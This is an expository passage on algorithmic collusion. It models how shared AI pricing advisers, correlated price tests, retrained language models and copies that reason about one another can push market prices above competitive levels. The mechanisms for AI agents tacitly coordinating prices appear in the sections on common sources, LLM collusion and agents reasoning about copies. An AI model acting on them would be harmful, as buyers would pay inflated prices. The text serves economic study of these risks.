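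However, some of the behaviour in Lee's markets does not depend on the number of sellers. The Claude and Gemini sellers opened at the same high price in every run and did not respond to most later price cuts. A thousand copies of either model might do the same, at least until one tried undercutting the rest and gained a lot. Their owners might intervene sooner if the price hurt profits. In four of Lee's runs, all four Gemini sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the Nash profit.

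## One decision-maker behind many agents

In the language-model markets above, each model set prices for one seller, even when all the sellers used the same model. A company that supplies pricing software to many sellers could instead set it to maximise their combined profit. If the sellers followed the software's advice, they would act as a coalition without agreeing on quotas or even knowing about each other. A model, vendor or platform that sets or recommends the actions of many agents is a *common source*.

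### Counting sources instead of sellers

An invented market illustrates what a common source does to the usual argument about size. It has infinitely many sellers, each negligible, and a seller with output *q* earns

*q*(*a* − *c* − *Q*) − κ*q*²/2

Here *Q* is the average output of all sellers, which determines the price, and the last term makes each extra unit cost more than the one before. A seller acting alone can't change *Q*, so it expands until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for, which happens at *q* = (*a* − *c* − *Q*)/κ.

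Now suppose that *K* sources each guide an equal share of the sellers and maximise their own clients' total profit. If a source raises its clients' output slightly, each client gains *a* − *c* − *Q* − κ*q* per extra unit. But average output also rises, by 1/*K* of the change, and the lower price costs each client *q*/*K*. The source stops expanding when the gain and the loss are equal:

*a* − *c* − *Q* − κ*q* = *q*/*K*

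In equilibrium all the sources give the same advice, so *q* = *Q* and

*Q* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 + κ + 1/*K*)

The price depends on the number of sources, *K*, not the number of sellers. A single source chooses the joint-monopoly output, (*a* − *c*)/(2 + κ). As *K* grows, output approaches the competitive level, (*a* − *c*)/(1 + κ). If κ is zero, the margin is (*a* − *c*)/(*K* + 1), which is the Cournot margin with *K* sellers, so a million sellers that follow two programs would charge the same price as two firms.

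In the table, κ and *a* − *c* are both 1. It describes the market with rising costs from the section on coalitions, where a voluntary cartel was stable only with three members.

| Sources | Output per seller | Margin over *c* | Profit per seller | Collusion index | Profit of one seller that ignores the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.160 | 0.84 | 0.180 |
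| 3 | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.153 | 0.67 | 0.163 |
| 5 | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.145 | 0.47 | 0.149 |
| 10 | 0.476 | 0.524 | 0.136 | 0.27 | 0.137 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.126 | 0.03 | 0.126 |

Two sources capture 84% of the extra profit available from joint monopoly, and even ten capture about a quarter. The last column shows why it matters whether sellers follow the advice. A seller that works out its own best output earns a third more than one that follows the advice when there is a single source, but only 3% more when there are five, so with five it has little reason to check the advice.

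A source also has some power if it guides only part of the market. If one source guides half the sellers and the rest act alone, the margin rises from 0.500 to 0.545, the same as when five sources cover the whole market. The source's clients earn 6% more than under competition, and the other sellers earn 19% more. If the source guides only a tenth of the sellers, the margin rises only to 0.502.

### Advisers as players

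In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) study common sources in a much wider range of situations. They start from a game with a fixed number of roles, such as buyer and seller, and imagine a vast population playing many copies of it at once. Each player follows instructions from one of a few sources, called guidance providers. Players are matched at random, and none knows which source its opponents follow. Each source chooses instructions to maximise its clients' total payoff, so the original game becomes a game between the sources.

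One of their examples is online advertising. Advertisers set budgets and targets, but many leave the bidding for each slot to a *demand-side platform*. A few platforms handle most of this buying, so one platform may bid for several advertisers that want the same slot.

In a single round, shared guidance can change the equilibrium only if some source guides more than one role in the same interaction. Suppose buyers and sellers haggle in pairs, and one source advises every seller but no buyers. The sellers never interact with each other, so advice to one has no effect on what another earns. The source therefore maximises their total payoff by maximising each seller's payoff separately. Shaki and colleagues prove that the overall outcomes in such cases are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. This result does not rule out collusion in a market where sellers compete directly, because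 there a source's clients affect one another's payoffs.

Their main example of a changed equilibrium is a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get −2 each, and two who defect get −4 each. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −5. Players who choose for themselves always defect. But suppose one source guides 90% of the players in each role and another guides the remaining 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large source tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large source's clients mostly meet each other and average

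0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3

The small source's clients mostly meet cooperators and average

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4

Both groups do better than the −4 they would get without guidance, but the smaller source's clients gain more. Shaki and colleagues prove that this happens in every prisoner's dilemma of this form once the larger source's share is big enough. The same pattern appears in the invented market. If two sources guide 90% and 10% of its sellers, the small source's clients produce 0.58 each instead of 0.34 and earn 28% more. They profit from the larger group's restraint, as firms outside a cartel do.

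Cooperation disappears if the guidance is divided among enough sources. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by at least 1 and raises its opponent's by at most 4. A source counts the opponent's gain only if the opponent is also its client, so a source with less than a quarter of the players never recommends cooperation. With five equal sources, each has only a fifth of the players, so everyone defects again.

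Guiding a larger share of the players can help a source's clients. In a game where three players choose between two options and those in the majority split a prize, the clients of a source with 90% of the players do better than those of a source with 10%. Shaki and colleagues also describe a ten-player game in which exactly four players must match to win. A source that guides four roles earns an average of 12.25 per client, compared with 9.998 for one that guides five and nothing for one that guides only one.

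### Cheating by a source

If the sources meet repeatedly, they can also collude with one another. Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem for patient sources. It is similar to the ordinary one for individual players, except that each source may still make a tiny gain by deviating.

The hard part of the proof is identifying who cheated. The sources can see how players behave overall but not whose advice each player followed. If 1% too many sellers cut their prices, and three sources each advise some of those sellers, any of the three could be responsible.

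The proof solves this by reviewing one source at a time. The source under review occasionally tests the others by giving all its clients an unusual instruction, at random moments that only it knows. If another source cheats at the same moment, the total change in behaviour is larger than the source under review could have caused alone. That clears the source under review, and the review moves on to the next one. If the source under review is the cheat, nothing clears it, but unusual behaviour appears more often than its tests should produce. The others then punish it for a fixed period.

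When only a few sources guide the sellers, a source that cheats changes the behaviour of a large part of the market, so its cheating is much easier to notice than one small seller's. The discount factor needed to sustain collusion also falls, from 0.996 for a thousand independent Cournot sellers to 0.53 for two sources that guide them. The theorem does not imply that sources will find the necessary strategies, which are elaborate and require every source to know what share of each role the others guide.

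### Whose payoff the source maximises

All these results assume that a source maximises its clients' total payoff. Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that today's language models and decision-support systems are typically optimised to be useful to the individual user, and they present their theory as a look ahead rather than a description of current products.

The assumption is decisive in the invented market. Suppose a source gives each seller the output that is best for that seller, taking the price as given. Every seller then produces (*a* − *c*)/(1 + κ), the competitive output, even if one source advises the whole market. More generally, suppose the source gives a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to the harm that one client's output does to its other clients. Output is then

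*Q* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 + κ + λ/*K*)

One source with λ = 0.1 has the same effect as ten sources that each maximise their clients' total. It is therefore hard to predict a source's effect on prices from its market share without also knowing its objective.

Shaki and colleagues give two reasons to expect sources to move towards maximising total payoffs. Learning algorithms have already found collusive strategies that nobody programmed into them, and developers train language models on users' approval, which may roughly track how well users do overall. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a user who approves of a profitable answer does not consider how it reduced other users' payoffs. Training on approval would favour restraint only if the developer compared users' satisfaction when everyone got restrained advice with their satisfaction when nobody did.

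Shaki and colleagues also assume that clients always obey and never change source. They cite evidence that people often follow AI advice even against their own judgement. But in their prisoner's dilemma, a client that moved from the large source to the small one would improve its average payoff from −2.3 to −0.4. If many clients moved, the large source would shrink until cooperation was no longer worthwhile. They leave switching to future work.

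### Two sellers and one retrained model

A model might also learn to recommend high prices without anyone choosing that objective. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers that take advice from the same language model and each charge a high or a low price. In one example, the sellers earn 3 each if both charge the high price and 2 each if both charge the low price. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. A seller therefore earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does.

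In each round the model is in a high-price or low-price mode that the sellers can't observe. It is in the high-price mode with a probability that Cao and Hu call its *propensity*. Each seller separately receives a high-price or low-price recommendation, which matches the mode with a probability called the *output fidelity*. From time to time the provider retrains the model on the sellers' results. The propensity rises if sellers that received the high-price recommendation earned more on average than those that received the low-price one, and falls otherwise.

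Suppose the propensity is 0.5 and the fidelity is 0.85. The two sellers then receive the same recommendation in 74.5% of rounds, so a seller told to charge the high price earns on average

0.745 × 3 + 0.255 × 1.5 = 2.62

and a seller told to charge the low price earns

0.745 × 2 + 0.255 × 3.5 = 2.38

Sellers that receive the high-price recommendation earn more because their rivals have usually received it too. High prices therefore appear more profitable, and retraining makes the model recommend them more often. Comparing profits this way would mislead a seller deciding for itself, which would still gain 0.5 by cutting its price.

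At a fidelity of 0.7, the recommendations differ often enough to reverse the comparison, and high prices appear to earn 2.37 against 2.63. If *r* is half of what each seller earns when both charge the high price, the critical fidelity is

(1 + √((2 − *r*)/*r*))/2

Here *r* is 1.5, which gives a fidelity threshold of 0.789. Cao and Hu prove that the model always ends up in the low-price mode below this threshold. Above it, the starting propensity determines which of two stable outcomes the model reaches. With a fidelity of 0.85 and plenty of data at each retraining, a propensity that starts below 0.154 falls to zero, while one that starts higher settles at 0.846. At 0.846, sellers charge the high price about 74% of the time and earn an average of 2.74. With perfect fidelity, the propensity approaches one from any starting point strictly between zero and one.

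Cao and Hu point out that ordinary caution may increase fidelity, because firms that want consistent prices reduce the randomness in the model's answers and seldom override them. Infrequent retraining can also favour high prices, because more data at each update leaves less noise to push the propensity below the critical starting level. Cao and Hu ran 20 simulations for each of four retraining intervals, all starting from a propensity of 0.5. Prices ended up high in 15% of runs when the model retrained after every round, 70% when it retrained after four, 95% after 16 and 100% after 64.

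The analysis assumes that both sellers share the same mode in each round. If the model drew a new mode for each request, one seller's recommendation would carry no information about its rival's. The high price would then earn 0.5 less on average, and retraining would always lower the propensity. A shared mode is plausible if both sellers' prompts contain the same market news, but less so if the mode varies because of randomness in generating each answer. The provider also has to learn how profitable its advice was. Cao and Hu argue that it could infer this from whether sellers keep following the advice, which is a much noisier signal than profit.

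Cao and Hu leave open what happens with more than two sellers. The answer may depend on how much one seller's low price hurts the others. In their example, a seller that charges the high price gives up 0.5 of its own profit and adds 1.5 to its rival's. If this 1.5 is spread evenly over all the rivals in a larger market, the comparison between recommendations is the same for any number of sellers, and the critical fidelity stays at 0.789. But if the cheapest seller takes every customer, a single low recommendation can leave all the high-priced sellers with no sales. Even with a fidelity of 0.95, a hundred sellers would all receive the high recommendation in only 0.6% of high-price rounds.

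The revised paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu, 2026), adds that the market becomes more competitive when sellers use several AI providers, receive noisier recommendations or follow advice less closely. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, prove that prices converge to the competitive level when sellers learn separately, each estimating demand for itself and taking its rivals' prices into account.

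### A population taken as given or moved as one

Mathematicians describe the general difference between many independent agents and one planner using the *mean-field limit*, an idealised market with infinitely many agents, each responding only to the distribution of everyone's actions or circumstances. In this limit, either each agent chooses its own behaviour or one planner chooses for all of them.

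In a *mean-field game*, each agent takes the population as given and finds its best response. The population is in equilibrium when everyone's best responses reproduce it. In *mean-field control*, a planner chooses one rule for everybody, taking into account how the rule changes the population. *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics* (Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière, 2021) describes this as the problem of a social planner who minimises the average cost across the population. The two solutions generally differ, even when the agents and their costs are the same in both problems.

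In the invented market with κ = 1 and *a* − *c* = 1, an agent in the mean-field game maximises *q*(1 − *Q*) − *q*²/2 with *Q* held fixed. Its best output is 1 − *Q*, which equals the population's output only when *Q* = 1/2. The planner replaces *Q* with *q* before maximising and chooses 1/3. The outputs 1/2 and 1/3 are the outcomes with infinitely many sources and with one source, respectively. The planner maximises the sellers' combined profit, so the "social" optimum is the best outcome for sellers, not buyers.

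### One algorithm with two speeds

Angiuli and colleagues showed that a single Q-learning method can find either solution. The program keeps the usual table of values, along with an estimate *m* of how the population is distributed over the possible states. After each step it updates the values by the usual Q-learning rule, except that profit now also depends on *m*. It updates the population estimate by the rule

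*m* ← *m* + η[**1**(*s*′) − *m*]

Here **1**(*s*′) is the distribution with all its weight on the new state *s*′. The rate η controls how quickly the population estimate changes, and the learning rate α does the same for the values.

If η is much smaller than α, the population estimate hardly moves while the values adjust to it. The program therefore learns a best response to a nearly fixed population, and the estimate then drifts towards the population that this response would produce. The process settles at an equilibrium of the mean-field game. If η is much larger than α, the population estimate keeps up with every change in the program's behaviour. The values then reflect what happens when all the agents change together, which leads to the planner's solution.

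The 2021 paper extends the method to cases where agents affect one another through their actions, as sellers do when they choose output. As a simple illustration, suppose sellers in the invented market can produce only 1/3 or 1/2. A seller's profit is then:

| | Others produce 1/3 | Others produce 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller produces 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| Seller produces 1/2 | 0.208 | 0.125 |

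With a slow population estimate, the program compares two numbers in the same column. Producing 1/2 is better in both columns, so the program settles there. A program that solves the planner's problem compares the cases where everyone produces the same amount. It chooses 1/3, which yields 0.167, over 1/2, which yields 0.125.

To make that second comparison, the planner's version of the program needs a separate fast estimate of the population for every combination of state and action. *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2024) identifies this requirement in proving that the method converges. In the example, the program needs one estimate for a population that produces 1/3 and another for a population that produces 1/2. With only one estimate, it could not settle at 1/3, because 1/2 would look better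 against the same population.

Their proof covers cases where one rate becomes negligible relative to the other. *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves convergence for any fixed ratio of the rates, up to a small remaining error, provided the rates stay within certain limits. But there may be several resting points, and the theorem does not identify which one the program will reach. In a toy example with two stable resting points, rates of 0.001 for the population and 1 for the values led to one, and swapping the rates led to the other. The starting point made no difference in the simulations.

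Markets with a few sources lie between these extremes. *Analysis of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Control Games* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2024) studies many large groups that cooperate internally and compete with each other. The program updates its estimate of its own group fastest, its Q-values more slowly and its estimate of the whole population slowest. But the theory assumes that the number of groups, like their size, goes to infinity. If sellers interact only through a single market price, each group's influence on that price vanishes and the outcome is competitive. For a few large coalitions, the paper refers readers to the separate theory of mean-field type games.

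### Separately owned sellers

Separate owners have no reason of their own to choose the planner's version of the two-speed algorithm, unless they expect others to match their choice. The planner's version works because it calculates profits as if the whole population changed its output with the program. A seller that ran it alone would learn to produce 1/3 while everyone else still produced 1/2, and would earn 0.111 instead of 0.125. If all sellers ran it, each would earn 0.167, but any one of them could earn 0.208 by going back to the other version. The algorithm therefore does not imply that independent sellers will drift into monopoly if their programs update quickly.

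A common source can make that choice for all of them, perhaps without intending to. Suppose a vendor's software recommends that every seller produce 1/2, and the vendor tests a version that recommends 1/3. If it gives the new version to 1% of the sellers in a city, the price hardly changes. Those sellers earn about 0.111 while the rest earn 0.125, so the vendor drops the new version. If it instead gives the new version to every seller in one city and compares that city with another, sellers earn 0.167 in the first city and 0.125 in the second, so the vendor adopts the new version everywhere. In both tests the vendor is looking for the software that earns its clients more, but only the citywide test includes the profit they gain from a higher price.

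## Separate agents that choose alike

Agents that serve only their own owners have no reason to consider their effects on one another, unlike a vendor that tests prices across a whole city. Their choices may still vary together, perhaps because they test prices at the same hour or run on similar models. These *correlated strategies* violate the independence assumption of the large-market theorems, even if no source maximises its clients' total payoff.

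### Price tests that coincide

A common way to set a price is to vary it slightly, record sales, fit a line through the results and charge whatever price looks most profitable on that line. Suppose that unit cost is zero and that a seller's demand is

*a* − *b* · (own price) + γ · (average rival price)

The seller fits its line using only its own prices and sales. If rivals' test prices are uncorrelated with its own, their effect averages out, and the seller correctly finds that raising its price by one unit loses *b* sales. But suppose all sellers run tests of the same size and any two sellers' test prices have a correlation of ρ. When the seller's price is one unit higher, the average rival price tends to be ρ higher, which restores γρ of the lost sales. The seller therefore estimates a slope of *b* − γρ and underestimates how many sales it would lose by raising its price alone.

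The seller stops adjusting when its sales equal the estimated slope times its price, because a slightly higher price then seems to lose as much as it gains. If everyone charges *p*, each seller sells *a* − (*b* − γ)*p*, so prices settle where

*a* − (*b* − γ)*p* = (*b* − γρ)*p*

which gives

*p* = *a*/(2*b* − γ − γρ)

This is the Nash price when ρ is 0 and the joint-monopoly price when ρ is 1. The table uses *a* = *b* = 1 and γ = 0.8. Its last column shows how much more one seller could earn by switching to its true best price while the others kept their current prices.

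| Correlation ρ | Estimated slope | Price | Profit as a multiple of Nash profit | Further gain from switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 6.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.60 | 22.5% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.50 | 1.80 | 80% |

The number of sellers does not appear in the formula. In a larger market each rival has less effect on a seller's sales, but there are more rivals, and their tests are just as correlated with the seller's own. A thousand sellers with a correlation of 0.5 would charge 1.25, just as two would.

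Each seller in this market misjudges demand, but none punishes a rival or holds back for the others' sake. At low correlations the mistake costs a seller little. At ρ = 0.25 every seller earns 15% more than at the Nash price and could gain only another 1.3% by correcting its estimate, so its owner might never notice the error. Bichler and colleagues cite Hartline's argument that non-competitive behaviour by individual firms explains some supracompetitive prices better than collusion does, and that description fits these sellers well.

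### Why tests coincide, and what sellers can see

*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons why separate sellers might test prices at the same time. Online marketplaces limit how often software can send requests, so programs tend to change prices in batches at the same clock times. One repricing tool may send out updates for many clients at once. A shift in demand can prompt many programs to start testing again, and a marketplace-wide sale moves many prices on the same day.

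Sellers may leave rivals out of their estimates because their data on rivals is poor. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) gives the example of petrol station software that records the station's own prices constantly but relies on the manager to check nearby stations occasionally.

Light and Wang prove that, under certain conditions on demand, sellers who learn in this way end up acting as if their rivals' prices would move with their own. Economists call this a *conjectural variations equilibrium* and have usually treated the expected response as something a firm believes. Here it comes from the data, and no seller need hold any such belief. If each seller sees only its own results and tests just two prices, the response that seller *i* implicitly expects from seller *j* is

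Pr(*j* tests high when *i* tests high) − Pr(*j* tests high when *i* tests low)

Independent tests make this zero, and tests on a common clock make it one.

The bias disappears if every seller includes all its rivals' prices in its estimate. Prices then converge to the Nash level even when tests are correlated. In the linear example, adding the average rival price would be enough. But this remedy fails if all prices always rise and fall together, because no amount of data can then separate the effect of a seller's own price from that of its rivals' prices.

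Seeing only some rivals' prices can have the opposite effect and push prices below the Nash level. Suppose two small sellers watch a major seller but not each other. Their tests each have a correlation of 0.6 with the major seller's and 0.1 with one another's. Once a small seller allows for the major seller's price, the other small seller's price tends to be low when its own is high, with a coefficient of

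(0.1 − 0.6²)/(1 − 0.6²) = −0.41

Each small seller then overestimates what a price rise would cost it and charges too little. This does little to protect buyers in a large market, because many prices can't all move opposite to one another. With a hundred similar small sellers, the coefficient can't be lower than about −0.01 but can be close to 1.

### Correlation that sellers create by learning

Agents' price tests can become synchronized without a shared clock. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, simulated two sellers that used the UCB bandit algorithm and ignored each other's prices. The Nash price was 0.40 and the monopoly price was 0.80. After two million rounds, the median price was 0.47 when profits were very noisy and 0.75 when they had little noise. The two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in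 3% of the noisiest runs and 69% of the least noisy ones.

Hansen and colleagues explain this with a proof for the case of two prices and no noise. A UCB seller tries every price once before repeating any, so in the first two rounds each seller charges the high price once and the low price once. If they go in the same order, both record the profit from two high prices and the profit from two low ones. If they go in opposite orders, both record the profit from being undercut and the profit from undercutting. Either way, their records are identical, so they make the same choice in every later round. From then on, neither observes what happens when only one of them cuts its price, and the share of rounds with low prices shrinks to zero.

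Enough noise makes the records differ and breaks the pattern. Sellers that explored at random instead of using UCB charged about 0.41 at every noise level. However, *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) finds that a little randomness, such as breaking ties at random, may not be enough to prevent persistently high prices. Noise probably protects better in markets with many small sellers, since a seller with few customers has proportionally more erratic sales, but it does not protect against a common clock.

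The outcome also depends on what sellers already know. In their online appendix, Hansen and colleagues summarise a 2015 study by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt of two sellers that each fit a line to their own data and run no deliberate tests. If the sellers already know the slope of demand and learn only its overall level, prices converge to the Nash level. If they know the level and learn the slope, prices converge to the monopoly level. If they learn both, prices can end up above or below the Nash level, depending on where they start.

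Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, asked which of these results is likely when sellers start with independent tests. In their model, each seller tests prices for a while, then stops testing and charges whatever price looks best given its own past sales. Sellers that start with similar prices tend to move in the same direction when they begin optimising. Their records then contain correlated price changes, which make demand look less sensitive to price and lead to more moves in the same direction.

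Baek and colleagues calculate the final price for sellers with the same average starting price, little initial variation and a long period of play. A starting price between the Nash and monopoly levels persists. Any other starting price moves to the monopoly level, or to the highest allowed price if that is lower. With *a* = *b* = 1 and γ = 0.5, the Nash price is 0.67 and the monopoly price is 1.00. Sellers that start at 0.80 stay there, while sellers that start at 0.50, below the Nash price, end up at 1.00.

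Having more sellers does not necessarily make prices above Nash less likely. Baek and colleagues consider clustered starting prices, where two sellers draw from a wide band and the rest draw from between those two prices. With γ half as large as *b*, the chance that the starting prices guarantee a final price above Nash is at least 37.5% for two sellers and at least 42.2% for ten. But if every seller draws independently from the whole range, the chance of meeting their condition for this guarantee shrinks exponentially as sellers are added.

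Wu and Zeevi are more optimistic because their sellers can keep testing. They prove that sellers that ignore their rivals still converge to the Nash price if their independent tests stay large enough. The proof requires a strict condition on test size, but simulated markets of three, five and ten sellers converged even when they were far from meeting it. If the tests fade, the final price depends on chance. In their two-seller simulations, most runs ended above Nash when both sellers tested equally, and prices clustered near Nash when one tested much more.

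A seller also has reasons to leave such an arrangement. A seller that tests prices far more than the others learns its true best price, while the others generally keep losing money by comparison. Constant testing is costly, and Wu and Zeevi show that a seller does better by including rivals' prices in its estimate, whatever the others do. They describe high prices among sellers that ignore their rivals as failures to learn.

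Light and Wang's sellers can reach the Nash price even though their price tests shrink over time. They estimate demand only from the latest batch of data, in which each seller tests around a fixed price. Wu and Zeevi's sellers instead use their whole history, including periods when all sellers' prices drifted together. In both models, a seller needs enough variation in its own price that is unrelated to its rivals' prices.

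### Errors that do not average out

Agents that run on language models may choose alike even when they have never learned from the same market. If their mistakes were independent, the mistakes would largely cancel out in a big group. Suppose instead that each of *N* agents makes an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average error then has variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

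The left-hand term vanishes as agents are added, but ρσ² remains as a floor. Another way to express this is the *effective number* of agents, meaning how many independent agents would have the same average error:

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

This can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 0.01, a million agents are worth at most a hundred independent ones.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between the trades of seven language models in 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, along with price trends, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, the researchers removed the part of its trading that the price gap explained and compared the rest across models. A single model's remaining trades had a variance of 0.021, and averaging across more models could reduce this only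 to 0.010. This implies an average correlation of about 0.5, so even a large number of such models provides only about as much diversification as two independent ones.

More capable models were more strongly correlated, while models from the same company were not significantly more alike than others. The 21 pairs in this comparison come from only seven models, so they provide less evidence for the trend than 21 independent pairs would.

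Copies of one model can be even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between any two copies' errors was about 0.7. By the formula, 40 copies were equivalent to 1.42 independent agents, and the measured figure was 1.48. The market with 40 copies chose the right answer 69.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

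Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to *preference optimisation*, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Errors by models from different families had a correlation of 0.40. The questions came from a test about common misconceptions, which may exaggerate the similarity. Even unrelated forecasters would show some correlation on such a test because all would find certain questions harder.

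Correlated errors do not by themselves give agents market power. They can move a price in either direction, and they usually lower the agents' profits. Suppose that the hundred Cournot sellers from the first section aim for their Nash output but all miss it by 5% in the same direction, with overshooting and undershooting equally likely. The average margin is still 0.0099, but it is 0.059 when they undershoot and −0.040 when they overshoot. Average profit falls by 25%, because the sellers sell most when the price is lowest. If the errors were the same size but independent, it would fall by only 0.25%.

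Shared judgement can make a market more accurate. In a simulation by Ross and colleagues, prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model read the same false claim that the asset's displayed value was 25–30% too high, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline once the replacement was complete. Such an error does not help anyone hold a price above its competitive level. Sellers gain only if correlation comes with a bias towards high prices, as in the price tests, or if firms take the correlation into account when they choose.

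### Choosing a model because it is correlated

*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) shows how firms might come to prefer models that make the same mistakes. In their model, two firms sell identical goods and decide whether to offer each customer a discount. Each firm has a program that predicts whether the customer would pay full price. Jo and colleagues prove that customers are worse off when the programs' errors are more correlated, provided both firms find it worthwhile to follow their programs.

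With more correlation, the firms less often offer a customer two different prices and more often both charge the full price or both give the discount. This helps them with customers willing to pay the full price, most of whom take a discount if either firm offers one. It hurts them with the other customers, who buy nothing when both firms ask too much. Write *R* for the ratio of full-price profit to discounted profit and θ for the share of customers willing to pay the full price. If σ is the probability that such a customer pays the full price when the other firm offers a discount, correlation benefits the firms when

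σ < (*R*θ − 1)/(2θ(*R* − 1))

So firms gain from correlation when customers are sensitive enough to price, because they then have more to lose from being undercut.

A firm may give up accuracy to use the same model as its rival. Suppose a full-price sale earns 2 and a discounted sale earns 1, three quarters of customers are willing to pay the full price, and σ is 15%. The rival's model classifies 80% of customers correctly. If the firm uses the same model, it earns 0.775 per customer. If it switches to a model that is right 83% of the time but whose errors are independent of the rival's, it earns 0.759. The more accurate model makes fewer mistakes but exposes the firm to undercutting on those that remain. Jo and colleagues prove that firms sometimes reject the most accurate model for this reason.

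No firm in this example needs to care about its rival's profit or communicate with its rival. However, the main model has only two firms. In a market with a hundred, a firm that undercut a shared high price could win many more customers, so the high price would probably be harder to sustain unless customers seldom compared offers.

### Agents that reason about their copies

An agent that knows it is one of many copies might take that into account when choosing. Suppose 1,000 players each choose whether to contribute to a public good at a cost of 1. Each contribution produces a total benefit of 3, split evenly among all players, so the contributor gets back only 0.003. Each player gains 2 if everyone contributes and nothing if nobody does. Sellers deciding whether to hold back output face a similar problem.

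*Causal decision theory* judges an action by what it brings about. One player's contribution does not cause anyone else to contribute, so it loses the player 0.997 whatever the others do. *Evidential decision theory* judges an action by what the player should expect on learning that it has taken it. Suppose a player believes that half of the players, itself included, will do whatever it does. If it contributes, it should expect 500 contributions from that half instead of none, so it expects to gain

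500 × 0.003 − 1 = 0.5

More generally, if a share *f* of the players mirrors one player's choice, that player's expected gain from contributing is 3*f* − 1, so contributing is worthwhile if *f* is more than a third, however many players there are. With a million players, a contribution causes a return of only 0.000003, but the evidential gain is still 0.5 if half the players mirror the choice.

The same reasoning applies to prices. In a large Cournot market, evidential sellers that each expect half of all sellers to mirror them would have the same margin as sellers in a two-seller market. In the market with price tests, an evidential seller that expected the average rival price to rise by ρ for each one-unit increase in its own price would charge *a*/(2*b* − γ − γρ). The seller that ignores its rivals reaches the same price because it misjudges demand, while the evidential seller would choose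 it knowing demand fully.

Critics of evidential decision theory say that it recommends actions that are only signs of a good outcome, not causes of it. In their standard example, a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Avoiding cigarettes would be evidence that one lacks the gene but would not prevent cancer. Defenders reply that people who already feel the urge to smoke learn nothing more about their genes from giving in to it. A similar point weakens the case for cooperating with copies. An agent that knows how its model usually answers may already know what the copies will do, and then its own choice gives it no further evidence. An error correlation of 0.7 therefore can't simply be used as the value of *f*.

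The main objection to causal decision theory is that copies who follow it all end up with nothing, while copies who contribute each get 2. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, isolates the disagreement. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. Causal reasoners take both boxes and usually find the closed one empty. They reply that the predictor has rewarded irrational people, and that taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more than taking one, whatever the closed box contains. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike is a version of Newcomb's problem.

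In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation on different grounds, which he called *superrationality*. If all the players are rational and know it, he argued, they will all reach the same conclusion, so each should choose whatever is best for everyone to choose. In the public-goods game, they should all contribute. This argument doesn't need the probabilities that an evidential reasoner uses, but it assumes that the players will choose alike, which is the point in question. A player who is confident that the others will contribute still gains by not contributing. When Hofstadter tried a prisoner's dilemma on 20 friends, 14 defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

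*Program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz developed in 2004, makes cooperation rational even for causal reasoners. Each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. Suppose all 1,000 players submit the same program, which contributes only if every other program is identical to it. If one player submits a different program instead, the others don't contribute, and that player's gain falls from 2 to zero or less.

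This arrangement is fragile because one stray character in one program ends the cooperation. Allowing some mismatches restores the incentive to free-ride. If 1,000 players use programs that contribute whenever at least 900 of them match, one player can change its program and keep the benefit without contributing. When exactly 900 programs match, none of their owners wants to change, but they gain 1.7 each while the other 100 players gain 2.7 each. Players also have to show one another their code and prove that they run it.

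*Similarity-based cooperation* requires less disclosure. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proposed a version in which players see only a number measuring how different their programs are, and cooperate if that number is low enough. They proved that this can support cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and showed that simple learning methods can find it. As in program equilibrium, the effect is causal, because changing one's program changes the number the other player sees.

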